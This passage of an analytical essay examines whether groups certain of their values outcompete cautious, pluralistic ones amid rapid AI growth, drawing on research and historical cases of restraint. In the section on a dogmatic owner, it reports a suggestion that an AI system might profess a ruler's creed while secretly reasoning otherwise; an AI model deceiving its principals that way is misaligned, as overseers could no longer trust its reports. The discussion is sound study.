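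How much ground a pause would lose depends first on whether AI research can accelerate itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* proposes testing whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can double the quality again. If each doubling of effort made the algorithms only 1.5 times as good, successive rounds would add 50%, 27%, 15% and so on, and the digital workforce would level off at about five times its original size. Estimates from past research leave both outcomes possible, with a good chance that quality would more than double.

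For physical industry, the most useful measurement is how long a set of robot factories, mines and power stations takes to produce a copy of itself, including the parts it buys from elsewhere. If that takes decades, even a long pause loses little ground. Economists should also check whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The loss from a pause stays fixed after the pause ends if the doubling time is constant, but keeps growing if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

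An actor that delays could limit its losses by copying the leader. If followers can reproduce everything the leader does within six months, and output doubles every year, the leader can never be more than about 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal follower. The gaps between today's AI developers give some early evidence of how quickly followers can catch up, but copying a factory may take much longer than copying software.

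In space, launch prices will be an early sign. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*, the case for orbital data centres depends on launch costs falling to around $100 per kilogram or less. At that price, companies would have a commercial reason to put large solar arrays in orbit. The next sign is the share of a solar collector's weight that a factory in space can make without supplies from Earth. While that share is small, collectors cannot multiply by themselves, and governments still have time to agree on who may claim what.

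## Whether groups certain of their values outcompete pluralistic ones

The earlier calculations rest on the unexplained assumption that a rival certain of its values grows faster than a cautious group. The usual reasons given are that people who are sure of their cause work harder for it, obey orders in a crisis, raise more children in it, and carry out threats that a doubter would not. They also spend less time arguing about goals. But a group that allows disagreement should find its mistakes sooner, attract talented people from elsewhere, and ally with groups whose beliefs it doesn't share.

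Most of the evidence for openness comes from pluralistic societies, which differ somewhat from cautious actors. Many people in these societies are certain of their own values and have only agreed on how to live beside people who are certain of different ones. But these societies can revise their laws and aims, which makes them the closest large-scale example of cautious actors available.

### When overconfidence pays

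Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, describe conditions in which false beliefs help, although we would expect them to be a handicap. In their model, two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, it gets the prize without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the prize. Each claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger, but it may misjudge its rival's strength. An overconfident individual also overrates its own.

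Overconfident individuals get into fights that realistic ones would avoid. But they also win prizes that stronger, more cautious rivals fail to claim, and they don't walk away from fights they would have won. If the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 2 by fighting, evenly matched rivals each gain 3 on average from a fight, so claiming the prize makes sense even if the rival claims it too. If each side loses 8 by fighting, they each end up 3 worse off on average.

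In the simplest version of the model, overconfident individuals take over the population when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. When misjudgements vary in size, the threshold drops to about 0.7, and below it underconfident individuals take over. Bias is more advantageous when individuals know less about their rivals. Moderately overconfident individuals still beat both those who always claim the prize and those who never do.

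The model seems to favour boldness in a contest for the long-term future, because the prize would be enormous and rivals' strength is hard to judge. Even if a war cost each side as much as the prize was worth, the ratio of prize to cost would be 1, still above the lower threshold. But overconfidence can spread in the model despite occasional disasters because selection averages over many contests, and a war that destroyed both sides would leave nobody to benefit from that average.

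The model is also about belief in one's own strength. Zealots don't always overrate their armies, and people with many moral doubts can do so too. But being certain of both one's values and one's strength can be ruinous. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors give the example of ISIS, which had a budget of about $2 billion in 2014. That year it went to war with a coalition backed by the United States, whose military budget was hundreds of times larger. By 2019 ISIS had lost all its territory.

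### Loyalty to one's own group

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated another possible advantage, favouring one's own kind. Their agents live on a grid and come in four colours. An agent that helps a neighbour slightly lowers its own chance of reproducing and raises the neighbour's chance by three times as much. Each agent inherits one rule for its own colour and one for the others, so it may help everyone, nobody, only its own colour, or only other colours. Agents that help only their own colour eventually make up about three-quarters of the population. Those that help everyone do well at first, but their share shrinks as the grid fills up.

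*Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* argues that we can learn little about ethnocentrism from this result. Offspring settle beside their parents, so an agent's neighbours of the same colour are usually copies of it. Colour is therefore a rough sign of kinship, and agents that recognise kin more accurately do better than those that rely on colour.

The original simulation also gives agents only blanket rules for dealing with outsiders. In *Implications of Reciprocity in the Evolution of Ethnocentrism and Cooperation*, Feng added agents that help their own colour and treat outsiders according to how outsiders behave. Strict ethnocentrism still dominated, but these moderates became more common than agents that help everyone. Most democracies resemble the moderates, since they trade with countries that keep agreements and arm against those that don't.

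The simulated agents have no beliefs. The simulations may explain why loyalty is useful, but people can be loyal to one another without agreeing about what is valuable.

### Why strict groups last

In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone tried to explain why people join churches that forbid ordinary pleasures. He argued that worship is more rewarding when others take part wholeheartedly, but every member is tempted to leave the effort to someone else. Strict rules drive away half-hearted members and leave the rest with fewer other ways to spend their time.

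Suppose half the members of a church each put in ten hours a month and the other half put in two, for an average of six. If strict rules drive out the second half, the average rises to ten, but the church shrinks to half its size. If members value the church in proportion to that average, those who stay are better off as long as the burden of the rules is smaller than the benefit of the four-hour increase.

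In Iannaccone's original model, people choose either a very strict church or a very lax one. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, gives members different wages and finds that moderate churches can then dominate. Mild rules discourage free-riding without keeping out people who have different things to offer, such as money or time.

Communes are a harder test because their members must share work as well as worship. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the failure rate was constant within each group, about 4.5% of religious communes and 16% of secular ones failed each year.

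Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, compared the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century communes. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, but secular ones did not. *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) similarly reports that greater demands did not explain trust among 11 secular groups, including four American fraternities that demand a lot of their members. Strict rules may help only when members consider them sacred, in which case a group that doubts its own values would find them difficult to copy.

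Religion may matter less to the survival of communes today. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, traced 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. About 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect once they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other differences. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older and owned their land.

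That finding does not rule out a real effect. Missing data cut the sample to 233 communes, and the central estimate was still that religion raised the odds of survival by almost half. Controlling for age may also hide part of the effect, because religious communes will tend to be older if they last longer. The directories that Bader and colleagues used also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian sect, both of which have lasted for centuries.

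### Growth through children

A group can last without spreading to outsiders. During the twentieth century, conservative Protestant churches in the United States gained on the more moderate mainline churches. *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Hout, Greeley and Wilde, 2001) attributes 76% of the shift among people born between 1903 and 1973 to larger families and earlier childbearing. Mainline Protestants had not become more likely to convert to conservative churches, although the shift had looked like evidence that strictness attracts people. Hout, Greeley and Wilde's article in The Christian Century puts the effect of family size at 70% and attributes the rest to a steep fall in the number of conservatives who moved to mainline churches.

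The political scientist Eric Kaufmann expects birth rates to have a similar effect worldwide. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), he argues that secular people have few children, while the strictest believers have many and keep most of them in the faith. The Amish, for example, doubled roughly every 20 years, from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 250,000 in 2010, with almost no converts.

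Most religious groups have a much smaller advantage. According to Christianity Today, American women who attended services weekly were having about 2.4 children each in 2008. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, so a church with that birth rate and no converts grows only if it keeps more than seven in eight of its children.

Even the Amish population grows slowly compared with some forecasts of economic growth from AI. If output doubled every year, an economy would grow a thousandfold in a decade, while the Amish population would grow by about 40%. Once machines do most of the work and the fighting, the number of believers a group has will matter mainly in countries where they can vote.

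### Democracies at war

The best-known evidence that open societies win comes from Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002), which covers wars between states from 1816 to 1990. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started (93%), while dictatorships won 60% of theirs. When they were the targets, democracies won 63% of the time and dictatorships 34%. Reiter and Stam think that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters may remove them if they lose, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

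Alexander Downes objected in 2009 that these figures leave out draws and count states that joined a war later as if they had been its original targets. When he added the draws and separated the joiners, democracy no longer had a reliable effect on who won. The sample is small enough that adding three draws would lower the 93% to 78%.

Michael Desch argued in 2002 that many of the wars were not fair tests of whether democracy helps a country win. In some, the democracy was so much stronger that it would probably have won under any government. In others, democracies won alongside dictatorships. The largest case is the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land against Germany.

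Desch and Downes give good reasons to doubt that democracy helps states win wars, but neither finds that democracies fight worse than dictatorships. If restraint and disagreement were a serious military handicap, the effect should be visible in two centuries of wars.

### Growth and the flight of talent

Democracy may have a clearer advantage in economic growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, compares 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democracies after a slump, so a simple comparison could make recovery look like a benefit of democracy. After adjusting for each country's earlier output, the paper estimates that becoming a democracy raises output per person by about 20% over 25 years.

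That is an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year while it lasts. In an economy that doubled every year, a country could lose the same 20% by pausing for about three months.

Averages can also mislead, because a cautious actor has to worry about its most successful rival. Suppose democracies grow at 3% a year, while autocracies average 2% but vary so much that one in six grows faster than 5%. Among ten independent autocracies, there is an 84% chance that at least one exceeds 5%. That rival would be dangerous only if it kept growing that fast, but Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that countries with very rapid growth usually fall back towards the average.

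Nazi Germany shows how an ideology can drive away talent. In 1933 the government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and many left for Britain and the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who arrived. Althaus and his co-authors add that Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics", though it also lacked money and industrial support.

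Germany lost these scientists because of the groups it hated. A regime equally certain of its values, but whose values included welcoming talented people of every background, would have kept more of them. A closed regime can also stop people from leaving, as North Korea does, or steal what foreigners invent. But an open society has an easier task because it can attract people without forcing them to stay. More than 70% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States remain there afterwards.

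### How many fanatics there are, and what helps them

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, dividing humanity into good and evil people, and a willingness to use any means, including mass violence. A person can have one trait without the others. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical moral views for his time but stayed open to evidence and rejected violence. Fanatics are therefore only one kind of value-confident actor, though the most dangerous kind.

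To estimate how many fanatics there are, Althaus and his co-authors looked for polls on support for ideological violence, extended the results to countries without polls, and filled the remaining gaps with judgement:

| Type of fanaticism | Estimated number of people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 200–250 million | Polls on Christian control of American society and on violence in defence of Christianity in Africa |
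| Islamic | about 400 million | Polls on the death penalty for leaving Islam, suicide bombing and the 9/11 attacks |
| Ethno-nationalist | 50–400 million | Very little direct polling |
| Communist | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of Chinese Communist Party members are true believers, plus smaller movements |

These figures add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion. After allowing for people in more than one group, Althaus and his co-authors estimate 500 million to 1 billion, or 6–12% of humanity. They call this highly uncertain, and small changes in definition change it a great deal. Based on the polls, about 350 million Muslims supported death for leaving the faith, but only about 150 million thought suicide bombing was sometimes or often justified. In the United States, pollsters asked whether Christians should "exercise dominion" over society, and someone could agree without supporting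 violence. It is also much easier to tell a pollster that violence is justified than to commit it, and many of the polls are well over a decade old.

The people in the table do not form one group. Communists and religious fundamentalists usually regard each other as enemies, and nationalists from different countries often fight. Such rivals sometimes cooperate, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years, but open societies find it easier to build lasting alliances. Althaus and his co-authors count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together these three have about 0.5% of world output, while liberal democracies have about 75%. By the earlier formula, a bloc starting at 0.5% would need about 530 years to reach half of world output if it grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, and about 26 years if it grew 20 points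 faster.

Fanatics can partly make up for this by devoting a larger share of their resources to power. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian states do, and North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear weapons. But that is still less than 1% of the American military budget. Credible threats may help North Korea more than spending does, as they helped the value-confident actor in the earlier bargaining example.

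A lack of scruples helped Lenin and Mao seize power, but it has not always been useful. According to Althaus et al., the lethal medical experiments in Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan gave neither regime a large advantage.

Certainty can also lead to disastrous strategy. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and united a previously isolationist America against itself.

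### Whether the record is a fair guide

Survivorship bias makes both sides look stronger than they are. People notice Christianity, Islam and the Amish because they lasted, and forget thousands of sects whose members were just as certain. Studies of communes have the same problem if they start from directories, because a commune that collapses in its first year may never be listed. Bader and colleagues also left out 96 communes they could not trace, and thought many had probably folded.

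A similar error makes democracies look stronger in studies of wars. When a dictator overthrows a democracy, the country's later defeats count against dictatorship, as Germany's did after 1933. These studies therefore miss internal overthrow, one of the main ways a pluralistic society can lose. The sea has also protected Britain and the United States, two of the most successful democracies.

The larger problem is that almost all the evidence that openness makes societies stronger comes from the past two centuries. Kings and emperors ruled most people for thousands of years before that, and their societies were often the strongest of their time. Industrial economies needed educated workers who could solve problems for themselves. Such people are harder to keep in ignorance or fear, and they can refuse to work. Rulers who get their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens' skills and cooperation,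 and many of them have stayed in power without granting much freedom. If AI does most of the work, the rulers of any country with enough chips and electricity could be in a similar position.

### A dogmatic owner with a clear-thinking machine

AI might also remove the disadvantage of bad judgement. A ruler could keep the creed and let a capable system design weapons, run the economy and plan wars. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects some people to want this. In an interview that Althaus quotes in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he imagines someone building an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

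Good advice doesn't help a ruler who ignores it. Stalin dismissed many warnings in 1941 that Germany was about to invade. A dogmatic ruler with a better advisory system could make the same mistake, unless the ruler let the system act on its own conclusions.

How risky that would be for the ruler depends on the creed. Some creeds make false factual claims, for example that one race is superior to the others. The ruler must then either tolerate a system that rejects the claim or train it to accept the claim, which might damage its reasoning about other things. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that the system might instead learn to profess the creed to the ruler while secretly reasoning from evidence. The regime would stay competitive, but its ruler would depend on a system that had learned to deceive.

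A creed made up only of value judgments does not have this problem. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with temples can use accurate physics and economics as well as anyone else, so AI could remove their epistemic handicap entirely.

AI would reduce the other handicaps too. A regime that drives out its scientists could replace them with digital ones, which cannot emigrate. But it would still need chips, which may be hard to get for a country with few allies.

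But AI would also take away some of the zealots' advantages. Machines can work long hours and fight for an owner who is full of doubts, so devoted followers and large families would matter less. Zealots would still be willing to use means that others refuse, and their threats would still be easier to believe. Otherwise, the outcome would depend mostly on who started with the most resources and the best AI, which at present belong mainly to democracies.

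That helps only if they remain democracies. Althaus and his co-authors point out that the leading AI companies are in the United States, which is not guaranteed to remain a democracy. A fanatical movement with 0.5% of world output could not plausibly outgrow the United States in a few years, but it might not need to if it could take over the American government.

### Being firm about procedures

Karl Popper discussed this danger in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that a society that tolerates even people who are trying to destroy tolerance will eventually lose it, and he called this the paradox of tolerance. He thought it would be unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to use force against those who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists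 or pistols.

Karl Loewenstein, a legal scholar who had fled Nazi Germany, had made a more practical proposal in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He saw fascism as a technique for winning power that used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. He described laws that European democracies had used to fight back, such as bans on private militias and political uniforms, and urged other democracies to adopt them.

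Germany's constitution, adopted in West Germany in 1949, lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order, and it forbids amendments that would remove the basic principles of democracy or the protection of human dignity. These rules are a kind of lock-in, but they protect people's ability to change their minds about almost everything else. A cautious actor can defend them firmly without knowing which religion is true or how people ought to live.

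The danger is that governments will treat ordinary opponents as enemies of democracy. Suppose one radical party in twenty would end democracy if it could. A court recognises that party 90% of the time but also wrongly condemns 10% of the harmless ones. Out of every twenty radical parties, it would ban 2.8 on average, and 1.9 of those would be harmless. Laws against conduct do less damage than laws against beliefs, because a harmless party loses little when private armies are banned. The German court added another safeguard in 2017, when it declined to ban a far-right party because the party was too weak to achieve its unconstitutional aims.

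Defenders of an open society can also adopt their enemies' methods. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile during the Cold War. Militant democracy works only against threats from within, so it would not stop a foreign rival from growing faster.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test whether dogma still damages judgement when AI does the reasoning. Researchers could train one copy of a model to treat a creed containing false factual claims as true, train a second on the same goals without those claims, and leave a third unchanged. They could then compare all three on engineering, forecasting and strategy. If the first did much worse even on questions unrelated to the creed, dogmatic regimes' false beliefs would still put them at a disadvantage. If it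 did as well as the others, open societies could no longer count on that advantage.

Studies of communities should follow groups from the start and separately measure members' certainty, the demands the group makes of them, and their loyalty to one another. If strict groups of doubters lasted as long as strict groups of believers, a cautious group could copy the strictness without the certainty. If only the believers' groups lasted, doubt itself would make a group less likely to survive.

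There have been too few wars between states to support many conclusions, but there have been many more battles, and historians could compare how well armies of similar size and equipment fought under different governments. Economists could study the loss of talent by tracking countries that lose many of their AI researchers. If those countries keep pace because AI systems do the research, driving people away will hurt a regime much less than it hurt Germany.

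## What happened to states that restrained themselves beside expansionist rivals

Statistics on wars show how well democracies fight, but restrained states usually hope to avoid fighting. Some states have given up an army, a weapon or a chance to attack while a rival was still expanding. What the rival did next tests the selection argument more directly, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often states of any kind disappeared.

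### How often states disappear

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state (*The Return of Conquest?*, 2022). From 1816 to 1945, one state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so a typical state had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year, or 40% over a century.

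In the earlier example, an actor whose reflection would be 90% reliable could accept a total risk of 44%. A typical state of that period would have accumulated that much risk after about 114 years. But about half the states that died violently later came back. Poland, for example, disappeared as a state in 1795 and returned more than a century later.

These rates depend on which states one counts. Fazal finds in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The standard list of states, from the Correlates of War project, omits many in Africa and Asia. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset*, count 134 states in 1816 and find that the number fell until 1912, through unification and voluntary mergers as well as conquest. A later version of their data, described in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020),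 raises the total since 1816 from 363 states to 482. Colonial powers absorbed many states that the standard list omits, although some, such as Fiji, later regained independence, as *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books points out.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, while power was only weakly linked to survival. Each rival feared that the other would take the state between them, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. The buffer state could do little to solve this commitment problem by behaving well. Winning doesn't seem to help much either, since Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, finds that states that won their conflicts did not survive longer.

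After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal mostly credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and other countries wrote into the United Nations Charter and regional agreements. Altman doubts this explanation in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), because he finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare but states kept seizing small areas, especially thinly populated ones without a garrison. If a norm against taking land were responsible, those seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war, and that conquest declined because war did.

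If Altman is right, a restrained state is safer today only as long as attacking it would seriously hurt the attacker. Even on Fazal's account, the protection depends on enforcement. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer.

### Staying alive and staying powerful

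Surviving is much easier for a state than remaining a great power. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, observes that Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing to be great powers and survived while stronger states collapsed, although Germany occupied the Netherlands for five years. Sweden had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept competing and grew into the German Empire, but Germany's two attempts to dominate Europe ended with the country divided.

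Rendall concludes that competition between great powers selects for influence, not security. He compares it to a casino, where gambling is a poor way to earn a living but nobody reaches the top tables without making large bets. Great powers therefore tend to have expansionist beliefs and institutions, even though such beliefs often lead to disaster.

This only partly supports the selection argument. Those four countries lost influence when they left the contest, but they survived. That loss was tolerable because no winner could make its victory permanent. If AI allowed one to do so, a country that had stayed out and survived might have no say in what came next.

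### The Moriori in 1835

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of New Zealand, gave up killing altogether. Their ban, Nunuku's Law, is named after a chief who ended a war between their tribes. Davis and Solomon report in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia a tradition that this happened 24 generations before 1835, although current research suggests the Moriori reached the islands only in about 1500.

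In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship after a crowded voyage. The Moriori nursed them back to health. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles historical claims against the Crown, the newcomers had come partly because they believed the Moriori, who had a reputation for peace, would offer little resistance.

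When the newcomers began walking the land to claim it, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that the law was a covenant with their gods, and the council decided to keep the law.

The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the survivors. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* puts the number killed at over 200 and notes that the Moriori killed no Māori. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many from European diseases. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, because it gave the strongest rights to whoever had occupied the land in 1840.

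The Moriori people survived, and in 2020 they settled their claims with the Crown, which apologised and paid $18 million. When Parliament considered the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the tribe's branch on the islands, questioned its historical account. A committee replied that the account accurately summarised what Moriori and the Crown had agreed.

Nobody can know whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the newcomers but lacked their muskets and recent experience of war. They also had no allies, and the sea stopped protecting them once European ships could carry an invasion force.

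This is strong evidence against giving up force when nobody else will provide protection, but not against doubt. The elders refused to fight because they were certain that the law was sacred, while the younger men wanted to reconsider it.

### Britain and France in the 1930s

Britain and France kept their armed forces but gave up several chances to stop Germany early. Hitler rearmed in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, where Czechoslovakia had most of its border fortifications. Six months later he occupied Prague, and his army used Czech-built tanks when it defeated France in 1940.

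The theorist Kenneth Waltz expected that states trying to dominate their rivals would provoke coalitions that stop them. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, thinks the 1930s show how unreliable such coalitions are. One did eventually defeat Hitler, but he came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941, and if he had not invaded it, Germany would still have controlled much of Europe. Mearsheimer also cites three powers that came to dominate their regions because no effective coalition formed against them: Rome, the Qin dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the nineteenth century.

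Mearsheimer argues that a preventive war in 1936 would have been better than what happened, even though occupying Germany would have been difficult and costly. This is probably true, but the judgment relies on knowing what Hitler did next. People made a similar case for attacking the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, and waiting did not lead to a world war.

Historians disagree about how much choice the British government had. In 1940 the polemic *Guilty Men* blamed leaders who had misjudged Hitler and neglected Britain's defences. Many later historians emphasised Britain's weak finances, its scattered empire and a public that dreaded another war. R. A. C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), replied that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had passed up a real chance to deter Hitler through closer alliances.

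Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders appeased Germany mainly to buy time to rearm. The Royal Air Force received its first Spitfires less than two months before the Munich Agreement and had hundreds by the Battle of Britain in 1940. But Germany was arming too, and it gained Czechoslovakia's weapons and factories. Buying time helps a state only if it gains more from the delay than its rival does. Britain probably did in the air, but Czechoslovakia lost its independence.

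### Ukraine after 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, which accompanied Ukraine's decision to give up nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

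The Budapest Memorandum offered Ukraine "assurances", a word American negotiators preferred to "guarantees" because they did not want a duty to fight for Ukraine. The signatories agreed to consult one another if someone broke the promises, and to ask the UN Security Council for help if Ukraine was attacked with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there.

Whether Ukraine gave up a working deterrent is disputed. Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine needed to keep its nuclear weapons because nothing else would reliably protect it from Russia. But Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine would have had to take control of the warheads and maintain them, at great expense and at the risk of sanctions or a Russian attack. It therefore gave up a chance at a deterrent, which was valuable but far from certain to succeed.

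Ukraine had also let its conventional forces decay. In March 2014 its acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat, and Russia took Crimea almost without a fight. Eight years later, a much stronger Ukrainian army with Western weapons forced the Russians to retreat from Kyiv. The contrast suggests that neglecting its army did Ukraine serious harm, whether or not the warheads would have deterred Russia. Fazal thinks the weak Western response in 2014 probably emboldened President Putin.

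### Japan before 1853

Japan limited firearms and foreign contact for more than two centuries and kept its independence. Portuguese traders had introduced guns in 1543, and by the century's end Japanese warlords were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under government control. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, and it later confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki.

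Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this famous as a case of a society that mastered a weapon and then turned away from it. Historians of Japan have been sceptical. David Howell showed in 2009 that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from wild animals. The samurai kept guns too, but rarely had occasion to use them because the wars had ended. Ronald Toby has argued that Japan was never as closed as people often suppose, since it continued to trade with China and had diplomatic relations with Korea.

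Critics have weakened the claim that Japan renounced guns, but Japan did fall far behind in military technology. It could do so safely because the Tokugawa had subdued their rivals at home and no nearby power was trying to conquer Japan. The Tokugawa were also trying to stay in power, so their policy was closer to lock-in than to preserving options.

The disadvantages of restraint became obvious in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had nothing to match them. Within five years it had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The Tokugawa government fell in 1868, and its successors industrialised the country quickly and annexed Korea in 1910.

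Japan was able to catch up after a very long delay because the leading powers wanted trade and ports more than they wanted to rule it, and because they sold it machines and expertise. But it became an imperial power in the process, much as Schmookler's parable of the tribes would predict.

### Swiss neutrality and Costa Rica's missing army

Switzerland combined modest aims with strong defences. Neutrality did not stop France from invading in 1798, but the European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815. During the Second World War, Switzerland mobilised more than 400,000 men, fortified the Alps and prepared to destroy the rail tunnels that linked Germany and Italy. German officers drew up invasion plans, but Hitler never ordered an attack.

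Historians dispute how much the Swiss army did to deter a German invasion. A commission led by the historian Jean-François Bergier reported in 2002 that Swiss firms had supplied the German war effort, the national bank had bought looted gold, and the authorities had turned away thousands of refugees, many of them Jewish. Germany may have found a cooperative neutral country more useful than an occupied one whose tunnels the Swiss had demolished.

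Luck also played a part. Switzerland, Sweden, Belgium and Norway were all neutral, but Germany conquered Belgium and Norway. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really managed their foreign policies so much better than the other two.

Costa Rica went further and abolished its army in December 1948, after a short civil war. José Figueres, who led the winning side, may have acted on principle, but he also had good reason to remove an army that might overthrow him. Later that month, armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua, whose dictator, Anastasio Somoza, was hostile to Figueres. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, which sent investigators and pressed both governments to settle. When rebels invaded again in 1955, the organisation intervened again, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

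Costa Rica has remained independent without an army ever since. It also avoided the military coups that its neighbours suffered, and it could spend more on schools and health. But it relied on other countries' forces for protection, and the strongest of those countries had its own reasons to keep the region stable.

### American institutions after 1945

In 1945 the United States produced about half the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that it used this lead to build institutions that limited its own freedom of action. Allies gained a voice in American decisions through NATO and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. In return, they accepted American leadership and did not unite against it. The United States gave up some immediate gains in exchange for rules that would still suit it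 after its lead had shrunk.

This resembles the plan to gather power and accept limits on its use, and it offers some hope that a leader can reassure weaker countries. Ikenberry's critics doubt that restraint was the main reason the arrangement worked. Randall Schweller argued in 2001 that fear of the Soviet Union better explains the allies' cooperation. The limits were also loose, because the United States kept a veto in the Security Council and the largest share of votes in the International Monetary Fund.

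Restraint over territory also involved little sacrifice. Fazal notes that the United States had completed its own conquests, including the seizure of Native American land, before Woodrow Wilson championed other countries' borders. Rendall argues that the Western allies could compete less fiercely than the Soviet Union because they had much greater resources. Restraint is far easier for a leading country with a large surplus than for one that is barely keeping up.

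The arrangement also depends on whether later American governments want to keep it. In *State Death*, Fazal warned that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

### The naval limits of 1922

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3, and France and Italy accepted smaller shares. The five countries scrapped many ships and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, so a country could hardly build extra ones in secret.

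Japan had wanted 70% of the American total, not 60%. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be 50% stronger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio, but 67% stronger at 60%. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen bases on most of their western Pacific islands. Without stronger bases there, an American fleet would have found it much harder to fight near Japan. The treaty therefore strengthened defence as well as limiting the number of ships.

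American codebreakers had secretly read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew that Japan would settle for 60%.

The limits on battleships lasted about fourteen years. Countries competed in cruisers instead, until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too. Resentment of the limits strengthened Japanese opponents of restraint, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, a few months after his government signed the London treaty. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five years later.

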